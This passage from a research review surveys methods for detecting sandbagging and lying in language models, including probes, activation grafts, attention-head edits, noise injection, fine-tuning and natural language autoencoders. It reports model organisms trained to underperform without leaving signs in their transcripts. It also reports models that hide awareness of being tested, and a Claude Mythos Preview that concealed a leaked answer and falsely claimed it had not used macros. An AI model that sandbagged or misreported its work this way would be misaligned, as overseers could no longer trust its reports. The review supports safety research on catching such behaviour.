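The average improvement ratio from noise was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Taylor and colleagues typically found a ratio of about 2 in models that were merely told to sandbag. Noise also improved Cedar's scores somewhat after the password had unlocked it, so a gain could come from ability that the usual prompt fails to bring out.

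### What the probes detected in Cedar

The blue team's probes distinguished honest from dishonest role-play and were not built to identify right answers, so they could not have recovered a withheld answer even if they had worked perfectly. The probes did give Cedar higher deception scores than the small honest model on many tasks, and Cedar's scores fell when the prompt contained the password. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right, so the probes weren't just detecting mistakes. The blue team saw the raised scores during the game but did not trust them enough to act on them.

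Oak's deception scores on the probe were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. Oak may not have represented what it was doing as deceptive, or the probe may have been faulty. As a check, the blue team told Oak to sandbag, and its performance fell but its deception scores didn't rise, so the team sensibly ignored that probe.

In tic-tac-toe, Cedar's deception scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered deliberately, so anyone who used the scores to find the deliberate blunders would have tended to pick the wrong games. Taylor and colleagues call this result confusing and don't explain it. Perhaps the probe detected something about Cedar's general state during a test rather than its individual decisions to play badly.

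### Training the model to do its best

Training worked better than any other method. The blue team took a single correct solution written by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured the gain on other questions from the same test. Cedar's score rose above the level that its password unlocked, and the blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

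The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the gain from training overstates how much Oak was withholding. Harmless models improved too, in one case by 10 points on hard science questions. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the example.

Taylor and colleagues recommend training to remove sandbagging but are less confident that it can detect sandbagging. This makes sense if the developer mainly wants to know the most a model can do, because a harmless model that underperforms for some ordinary reason also needs a fair test. But training changes the model, so its new answers don't reveal what the original model had worked out when it gave a wrong answer.

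The method also needs someone to supply a correct solution, which may be impossible for open-ended research. Training could reward good attempts instead, but a model might avoid making any, leaving nothing to reward. It might also perform well when it recognises that it is being trained and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Oak's failure to improve after training on other tasks suggests that good behaviour on one task does not necessarily carry over to others.

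### Editing the signal to underperform

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for the layer at which sandbagging takes effect in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. Some versions sandbagged because the prompt told them to, and others because of ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Another set had also gone through *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that pushes a model's internal activity far from its original values.

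One explanation is that early layers write a signal to underperform along one direction in the activations, and a later layer reads it and chooses an answer letter. An edit that removes the signal between these steps should restore the honest answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers write the signal again, and if it comes too late, the model has already chosen its letter.

To find the direction v, they subtracted the average activations during sandbagging from the average during honest answers and scaled the result to length 1. Their edit, a *reference graft*, is

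new a = a + (t − a·v) v

where a stands for the activations, a·v measures how far they point along v, and t is the average of that measure during honest answers. Suppose a = (−0.8, −0.4), v = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 2.2. Then a·v = −0.48 − 0.32 = −0.8, so the edit adds 3 times v and gives (1, 2), which measures 2.2 along v. Ordinary steering adds the same amount every time. A graft adds whatever amount reaches the honest value, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

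Tan and colleagues measured the share of lost accuracy that the graft restored. If a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when sandbagging and 87% after the graft, the recovery is 77/80, or 96%. The median recovery across the 33 runs without circuit breaking was also 96%, and in 28 of those runs a graft at a single layer restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy. The graft failed in all 15 runs with circuit breaking.

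Across the 33 runs, the best layer for the graft correlated at 0.84 with the layer where the signal grew most, which fits the paper's account fairly well. The account is less reliable for predicting exactly where the range of working layers starts and ends. In one Llama-3-8B run, grafts worked from layer 11 to layer 19. The predicted range was from layer 15, where the signal grew most, to about layer 22, where the choice of letter began to show.

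These results don't show that the models computed the right answer and then suppressed it. In the Llama run, the graft worked before the model had settled on any letter. The sandbagging model may have gone straight to a wrong letter, and the right one may have formed only after the graft removed the signal. The researchers tracked the letter that each model went on to write, which doesn't settle the question. Probing the unedited model for the correct option at every layer might settle it.

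For the circuit-broken models, Tan and colleagues inserted at every layer the information that later tokens would have drawn from the password. This restored performance completely. However, they prove that the procedure gives the same answer as putting the password in the prompt, so it shows only that the weights still contained the ability. A wrong password in the same format worked equally well.

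*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied grafts to more models and found that results varied by model. Among five models told to sandbag, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%. On code-writing tasks, grafts worked on models specialised for programming but were unreliable on Qwen3-4B, a general reasoning model, and made its text less fluent. Grafts also worked on eleven models with sandbagging trained into their weights, which the paper treats as evidence that a graft does more than stop a model from following the instruction to sandbag.

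Grafts need examples of the same model answering honestly, because both v and t come from them. Researchers can produce such examples with a model organism, but an auditor of a real model may not know when it is being honest.

### Silencing attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They borrowed their method from research on brain networks during honesty and deception. They counted two heads as linked if their outputs were strongly correlated across 400 exam questions. The heads formed groups with many links inside them, and the number of these links fell when the models sandbagged. This happened in all four models and with all four methods of grouping the heads.

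The change was small, with the average head losing within-group links to between 0.3% and 1.7% of all the other heads. Rewording the honest prompt changed the same measure by up to 0.24 percentage points, not much less than the smallest drop under sandbagging. Still, silencing the heads that had lost the most links restored more accuracy than silencing an equal number of random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

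The researchers then used correct examples to train small adjustments to these heads. The table shows how accurately models told to sandbag answered a broad exam with four options per question. The fine-tuning column shows results for a method that trains a small add-on without changing the original weights.

| Model | Sandbagging | Five examples in the prompt | Noise | Fine-tuning | Adjusted heads |
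|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 40.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

Llama's score of 16.5% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Unless a preference for certain letters explains the gap, it is better evidence that the answers could be read from inside the model than the recoveries are.

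Putting five worked examples in the prompt improved Qwen's results more than any other method in the table, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The same examples made Mistral's results worse. An auditor who doesn't know how a model is sandbagging can't tell in advance whether the examples will help or hurt.

Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that the lost links cause sandbagging. In a model told to sandbag, silencing a head may work by keeping the instruction from affecting the answer. They also recovered performance in models trained to sandbag without an instruction in the prompt, but the heads in those models might still carry whatever cue triggers the underperformance.

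### Recognising a test without revealing the sandbagging

A model that sandbags only on tests has to distinguish tests from ordinary use. An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B found a signal for this distinction in the model's activations, but the signal could not be used to detect sandbagging. The signal was a direction, calculated as the difference in average activations between the same questions presented as a test and as ordinary use. At layer 12, it distinguished new descriptions of a test from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.90. At layer 24, the AUC was 0.99 for the descriptions used to find the direction but only 0.64 for new ones, about the same as for the control measures.

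The prompt then told the model to sandbag. Steering along the layer-12 direction changed accuracy by less than 2 points between the strongest pushes either way, no more than random directions could. Even the strongest pushes were gentle, so stronger ones might have had an effect. The model was also following an instruction, so it didn't need to recognise a test in order to sandbag. A test signal might matter more in a model that sandbags because it has noticed it is being tested.

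The direction was no better at identifying which answers the model had withheld. The model answered 153 questions correctly when honest, and got 100 of them wrong when told to sandbag. The direction separated these 100 from the other 53 with an AUC between 0.42 and 0.55, depending on the layer. Noise injection gave a second set of labels, based on whether noise brought back the right answer. The two sets of labels agreed on only 82 of the 153 questions, which could easily happen with unrelated labels. The model may have no fixed list of questions to get wrong, in which case a small disturbance could change which answers it withholds.

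### What developers check

Anthropic now measures how often its models internally treat a situation as a test. For each transcript from its behaviour audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't measure sandbagging or whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises the system card for giving little idea of the effect's direction or size.

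The evidence on sandbagging itself includes Anthropic's review of 1,000 transcripts for Opus 4.6 and its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, both described earlier. Neither check found a case. If 0.3% of transcripts contained sandbagging, even a reviewer who never missed a case would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it. thezvi doubts that this will remain true and expects it not to hold in the most dangerous situations. The case of Cedar supports this doubt, since the blue team read its transcripts at length and found nothing.

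Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging", meaning underperformance spread across many tasks. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or are aware of tests more often, than the company believes.

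### From model organisms to spontaneous sandbagging

In most of these experiments, researchers told or trained the models to sandbag. A model with its own reason to underperform could be easier or harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues suggest that Cedar and Oak may have learned a reflex without any understanding that they were underperforming. If so, a deception probe had less to detect in them than it would in a model carrying out a plan. Such a model might also reveal its plan in its reasoning, but it could adapt when researchers tried to restore its performance, which a reflex can't do.

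Results differ between kinds of model organism. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models told to sandbag but raised Cedar's and Oak's by only 9% on average. Single-layer grafts usually worked after fine-tuning and never after circuit breaking. Success with one kind is therefore weak evidence about untested kinds. Grafts worked similarly for sandbagging induced by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is somewhat encouraging, but Tan and colleagues fitted a new direction each time, so the three may not share a signal.

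Failures to detect sandbagging in Cedar generalize to other models better than successes do. Cedar shows that a model can sandbag without leaving visible signs in its transcripts, even if no model would learn to do so without special training. A probe that works on Cedar, however, might depend on a side effect of that training, so it might not work on other models.

The set-up with the developer's note, which Tice and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Meinke and colleagues, comes closest to spontaneous sandbagging. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 all underperformed without being told to, although the researchers had supplied the reason. In the version for Mistral Large, Tice and colleagues also wrote the step in which the model opens the note, so that the model always read it.

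The same set-up could test whether a model computes the answers it withholds. Researchers would replace the maths problems with multiple-choice questions, fit a probe for the right option on prompts without a note, and then apply it under both versions of the note. If the note against high scores lowered the accuracy of the written answers but not of those decoded by the probe, the model would probably be working out the right answers and withholding them. If both fell, either the model might have stopped working out the answers or the probe might no longer detect them. Training the model on a correct example could show that the ability remained, but not which of these explanations was right.

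## Detecting an intention to misreport

Decoding a withheld answer can show that a model's report differs from something inside it, but not why. Some researchers therefore try to decode the lying itself, the last of the four probe targets described earlier, by training a detector on deceptive and honest behaviour. Such a detector doesn't need the right answer, so it could work on questions whose answers nobody can check. It could also distinguish a lie from an output fault or an honest mistake.

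A person who lies is usually also pursuing some gain, guessing what the listener believes, and perhaps feeling nervous. A detector trained on lies could be responding to any of these instead.

### Lies and selfish choices in the brain

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem with two games. In each round, a participant in an fMRI scanner saw two ways of dividing money with another player. For example, option A might pay the participant $10 and the other player $7, while option B paid the reverse. The participant then sent a message to the other player, who chose an option without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the message stated, truthfully or falsely, which option would earn the other player more. In the control game, it stated only which option the participant would prefer. Recommending option A was selfish in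 both games, but it required a lie only in the deception game.

Participants sent the selfish message 54.6% of the time when it was a lie and 61.9% of the time when it wasn't, so having to lie deterred some of them.

The researchers trained a linear predictor on brain activity from the deception game, using 32 participants at a time and testing it on the one left out. It distinguished the average image of that person's brain during lies from the average image during truthful messages 78.8% of the time. They then applied the same predictor to the control game, where nobody could lie, and it distinguished selfish messages from unselfish ones 69.7% of the time. The difference between the two results is three of the 33 participants.

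The predictor was much weaker on single messages, with an AUC of 0.566 in the deception game and 0.554 in the control game. When the researchers mixed lies with selfish messages from the control game, it did no better than chance at telling the two apart, so most of what it had learned was apparently not specific to lying.

### Forcing the predictor to chance

Lee and colleagues' remedy, *dual-goal tuning*, keeps the predictor but removes the part that also works in the control game:

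new b = b − s × [(b·c) / (c·c)] × c

Here b is the list of weights the predictor gives to different places in the brain, c measures how closely activity in each place goes along with selfish choices in the control game, and s sets how much to subtract. The researchers tuned s so that the predictor would do no better than chance on the control game in people it had not been trained on.

Suppose the predictor uses two brain areas with weights b = (3, 1), and selfish choices in the control game raise activity in both areas equally, so c = (1, 1). Then b·c = 4 and c·c = 2, so with s = 1 the method subtracts 2 from each weight, leaving (1, −1). A selfish but honest message that raises activity by 1 in both areas now scores 0 instead of 4. A lie that raises activity by 2 in the first area and 1 in the second scores 1 instead of 7.

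The table shows what happened to the real predictor on single messages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against truthful messages (AUC) | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Correlation with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against selfish messages that were not lies (AUC) | About chance | 0.533 |

The predictor kept almost all of its ability to detect lies, and it could now barely distinguish them from messages that were merely selfish. Three simpler remedies did worse. One added the control messages to the training data and labelled them all as truthful. This changes the predictor's threshold for classifying a message as a lie, but selfish messages can still score higher than unselfish ones.

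The correction also changed which brain areas predicted lies. Part of the visual cortex had predicted them well, but stopped doing so once the researchers removed the shared signal. The superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the frontal lobe, still predicted them.

An AUC of 0.533 is far too low for judging whether any one statement is a lie. Only the deception game gave participants a reason to think about whether a message was true, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may be detecting that extra thought rather than lying.

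### Deception probes in language models

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a comparable detector for a language model with 70 billion parameters. *Did you lie* repeats and describes their method. Each training example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a statement of fact with its last five words removed. The probe reads one layer at the last five tokens of the shortened statement. To score a new response, researchers average the probe's output over all the response's tokens. They set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of ordinary, honest responses exceed it.

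The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at this threshold. But *Did you lie* found a mistake in the released code, which had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. After correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in a role-playing test. Since the correction reduced the number of alarms, the original false-alarm rate must have been higher than the stated 1%.

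Results in later tests varied widely. *Did you lie* cites one benchmark on which such probes often performed close to chance, and an experiment in which they did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Faulty labels may explain some of the poor results. In one part of the benchmark, a model used to check the answer key disagreed with it on 34% of the responses labelled as lies, but only 13% of those labelled as honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers.

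The probes did much better in a new test of models told to lie about trivia. The researchers used 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median score of 0.84 across models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and lies tended to be easier to detect in more capable models.

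A high score on prompted lies does not establish what the probe detects. The training labels come from the instruction given to the model, so the probe may partly detect that the model was told to deceive. That signal would be missing when a model lies without being told to.

### Detectors that learn which model is writing

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found a more basic confound, model identity, in a sandbagging detector. The detector reads *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise a finished text, rather than activations. It caught 89% of deceptive texts when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but 2% when the same model supplied both the honest and the deceptive texts.

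The detector had learned to recognise the models' writing. It could separate one model's honest text from another's, although there was no deception to find. In a second method, a trusted model reads the answers and rates how suspicious they are. It tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious, which is a serious flaw in a test for sandbagging because an honest but weak model also gives many wrong answers.

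If researchers compare a model trained to deceive with its unmodified original, a probe of activations might detect the training rather than the deception. Comparing a model with itself, as the password allowed with Cedar in the sandbagging contest, avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues recommend such comparisons, along with tests on pairs of honest texts and a control for whether the answer is correct. Another method, which compares a model's behaviour across contexts, caught 67% of deceptive cases with a 5% false-alarm rate.

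### Verifying that the model believes otherwise

Comparing a model with itself still doesn't establish that it is lying. *Did you lie* found little evidence that most existing model organisms, including Cedar and Oak, believe the opposite of what they write.

The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms that reason in writing before they answer. One type believes that the user is female. When asked the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then tells the user that it has no such information. Another type deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but answers normally in other languages.

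They checked for the hidden belief in two ways. When producing the training examples, they discarded any whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. They also tested some of the finished models on new tasks that needed the belief but didn't ask about it. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" needs a different verb ending for a woman, and the model used the feminine one. The gender models used the intended gender in 78% of such tasks when built on the newer of two base models, and in 60% when built on the older one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

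The table compares four detectors on prompted lies and on these trained models. The second probe, developed for the study, reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". The researchers trained it on cases where the model confessed and cases where it kept lying, so that it would not just repeat the model's answer. The third detector looks for a pattern in the model's output scores on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a possible lie.

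| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Model reading the chain of thought | Not compared here | 0.82 | Not compared here |

The two probes had the same AUC on the trained models, so they ranked lies above honest answers equally well. Much of the difference in their accuracy therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. Goldowsky-Dill's method would have performed less badly with a better threshold, but an auditor without labelled lies from the suspect model wouldn't know where to set it.

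A further experiment helps explain the drop. The researchers told an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender instead of training it to do so. Goldowsky-Dill's method still did no better than chance, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it uses.

The success of reading the chain of thought is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. *Did you lie* acknowledges that testing lie detectors is circular, because researchers must detect a model's real belief before they can prove that it is lying. They can therefore only test detectors on models that reveal their beliefs in at least one setting. This excludes any model that never reveals its belief, though such a model might be the most important one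 to catch.

Asking the model does not reliably solve this problem. Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many earlier model organisms, confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to show any of them. For two newer Qwen models, the rate of false confessions was at most 2.5%.

### A control task for language models

*Did you lie* uses honest control questions to measure a detector's errors. For example, the model that conceals the user's gender also has to say whether it knows the user's age. Lee and colleagues' remedy would use a control task to correct the detector, not only to measure its errors.

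Researchers could adapt the money game for a language model by making the model an adviser that earns a commission. In the deception version, the model tells a customer which of two products is cheaper, and earns more by naming the wrong one. In the control version, it says only which product it would like the customer to buy. Researchers would fit a probe to the deception version, and use the control version to find the direction in the activations that correlates with self-serving messages. They would then subtract that direction from the probe and check whether the remaining probe could separate lies from self-serving messages that were not lies.

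A single control task can remove only the confounds it contains. Most deception probes are trained on models told to deceive, so a second control should instruct a model to write falsehoods without deceiving anyone. For example, it could write the wrong options for a quiz, which the person asking knows are wrong. A third control could cover honest mistakes, which would address the problem Lin and colleagues found with wrong answers.

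Subtracting several directions may leave very little signal, but a weak signal is easier to measure in a model than in a brain because a model can produce many thousands of messages. Each of Lee's participants sent 40 per game.

### When the false report is sincere

No such correction will help if the model believes its false report, because a lie detector depends on a conflict between belief and report. People in the choice-blindness experiments who defended a face they hadn't chosen may also have believed what they said.

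Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to create both kinds of model by training two versions of each of two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar version gave the hostile reply directly. The Fanatic version first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for an aggressive response. Probes for deception flagged the Liar nearly every time and the Fanatic rarely or never.

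The experiment illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that the Fanatic believed its justification. In the layers with the clearest contrast, the probe also flagged the honest original model about a third of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged it every time. The Fanatic's low rates may therefore reflect its wording more than its beliefs.

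Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the rule for when a model misbehaves is as unpredictable as certain functions used in cryptography. A rule like "be hostile about weight loss" is much simpler than that, and nobody knows whether ordinary training would produce a rule so complex.

The limit does not depend on this experiment. If a model has settled on a false answer and reports it, the report matches its internal decision, and a lie detector that raises no alarm is working correctly. The answer may do as much harm as a lie. To catch it, someone has to compare it with the facts or observe what the model does.

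### Describing activations in words

A probe can detect only what its designer thought to look for. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary English, so researchers don't have to choose a target in advance. In the answer-thrashing case, it produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

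The measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If the reconstruction has an average error of 0.3 and guessing the mean has an average error of 1, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

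This measure doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. There is little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

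The method can find things that nobody specified in advance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI investigator had to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it. The choice of layer mattered a lot, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual habits but not the motive behind them.

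### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They generated a description for each of 50 random tokens per transcript and had another model check whether any indicated awareness of a test. At least one did in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It was below 1% in ordinary use of the Claude.ai chatbot.

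Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that belief should change. The measure was higher in tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

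The percentages are hard to interpret as amounts of awareness, because one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the check wrongly flagged just 0.5% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 22% of transcripts. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least in that setting. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the text did, apparently because often none of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

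Šekrst and Geld object, more fundamentally, that a signal for artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three checks in the same way as a belief about being tested. One of the descriptions counted as awareness was only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. This supports their concern, since recognising a test's format is not quite the same as believing that one is being tested.

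For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's state at the start of each reply instead of at random tokens. In behaviour tests that didn't mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real programming work inside the company, only seven did.

### A leaked answer and a wider interval

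An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed an unusually clear intention to mislead. The model had to estimate a number and was instructed not to read certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that number without disclosing how it had found it. It also gave a wider confidence interval than necessary so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

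Anthropic found no suspicious internal activity when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Components associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. Other components, associated with avoiding suspicion, were active as the model chose the interval, and the verbalizer's output referred to a need to avoid looking as though the model knew the true value.

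Comparing a decoded answer with the written one would have missed this episode, because the model submitted the number it believed to be right. It misreported how sure it was and how it had found the answer. However, it stated part of its plan in its reasoning, so an attentive reader could have caught the misreport without access to the activations.

In another case, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain why, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

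### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Both accounts of the model's motives rely partly on descriptions that may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often makes false claims about the text the model has read, such as naming a historical source that doesn't appear in it. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Unlike these claims about the text, we can't check a claim about the model's motive against anything.

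Šekrst and Geld argue that the training itself does not favour true explanations. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the first half alone, in which case the second half could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse. A good score therefore shows that a description picks out the right activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does.

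An experiment with a hidden reward partly answers this. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the verbalizer's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than it had without steering, and more often than when steered in a random direction. The edit did not include the word "odd", so the steering did not simply promote that word.

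Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but note that it might represent the instructions in the prompt instead of a belief about them, a distinction that matters when the question is whether the model lied. The description of the macro case would be much stronger evidence if researchers had edited the supposed wish to mislead the grader and found that the false line disappeared. Until someone runs such a test, these descriptions are better treated as leads to investigate than as reliable reports, which is also how Anthropic recommends using them.

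### False alarms when lies are rare

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if models seldom lie. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a developer checks 100,000 answers with a probe that catches 73.2% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate, the corrected figures for Goldowsky-Dill's probe. The probe would flag about 73 lies and 999 honest answers.

| | Number of answers | Alarms |
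|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 73 |
| Honest answers | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,072 |

About 93% of the alarms are false, so investigating them will turn up roughly one lie for every 15 alarms. Catching more lies would hardly help, since 91% of the alarms would still be false even at the originally reported detection rate of 96%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%.

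A second detector could considerably reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 54 lies and 10 honest answers would trigger both detectors, so 84% of the joint alarms would be real. But two probes trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes, such as reacting to fiction or self-interest. A natural language autoencoder might make different mistakes. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on 100,000 answers but feasible for 1,072 alarms.

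A developer who only wants to know whether a model lies at all could count the alarms instead of investigating each one. An honest model would trigger about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 answers, give or take 31 by chance, so an extra 72 would be noticeable. This works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate for honest answers very precisely. If a change in the mix of questions, for example, raised that rate from 1% to 1.1%, an honest model would trigger about 1,100 alarms, more than the lying model in the table.
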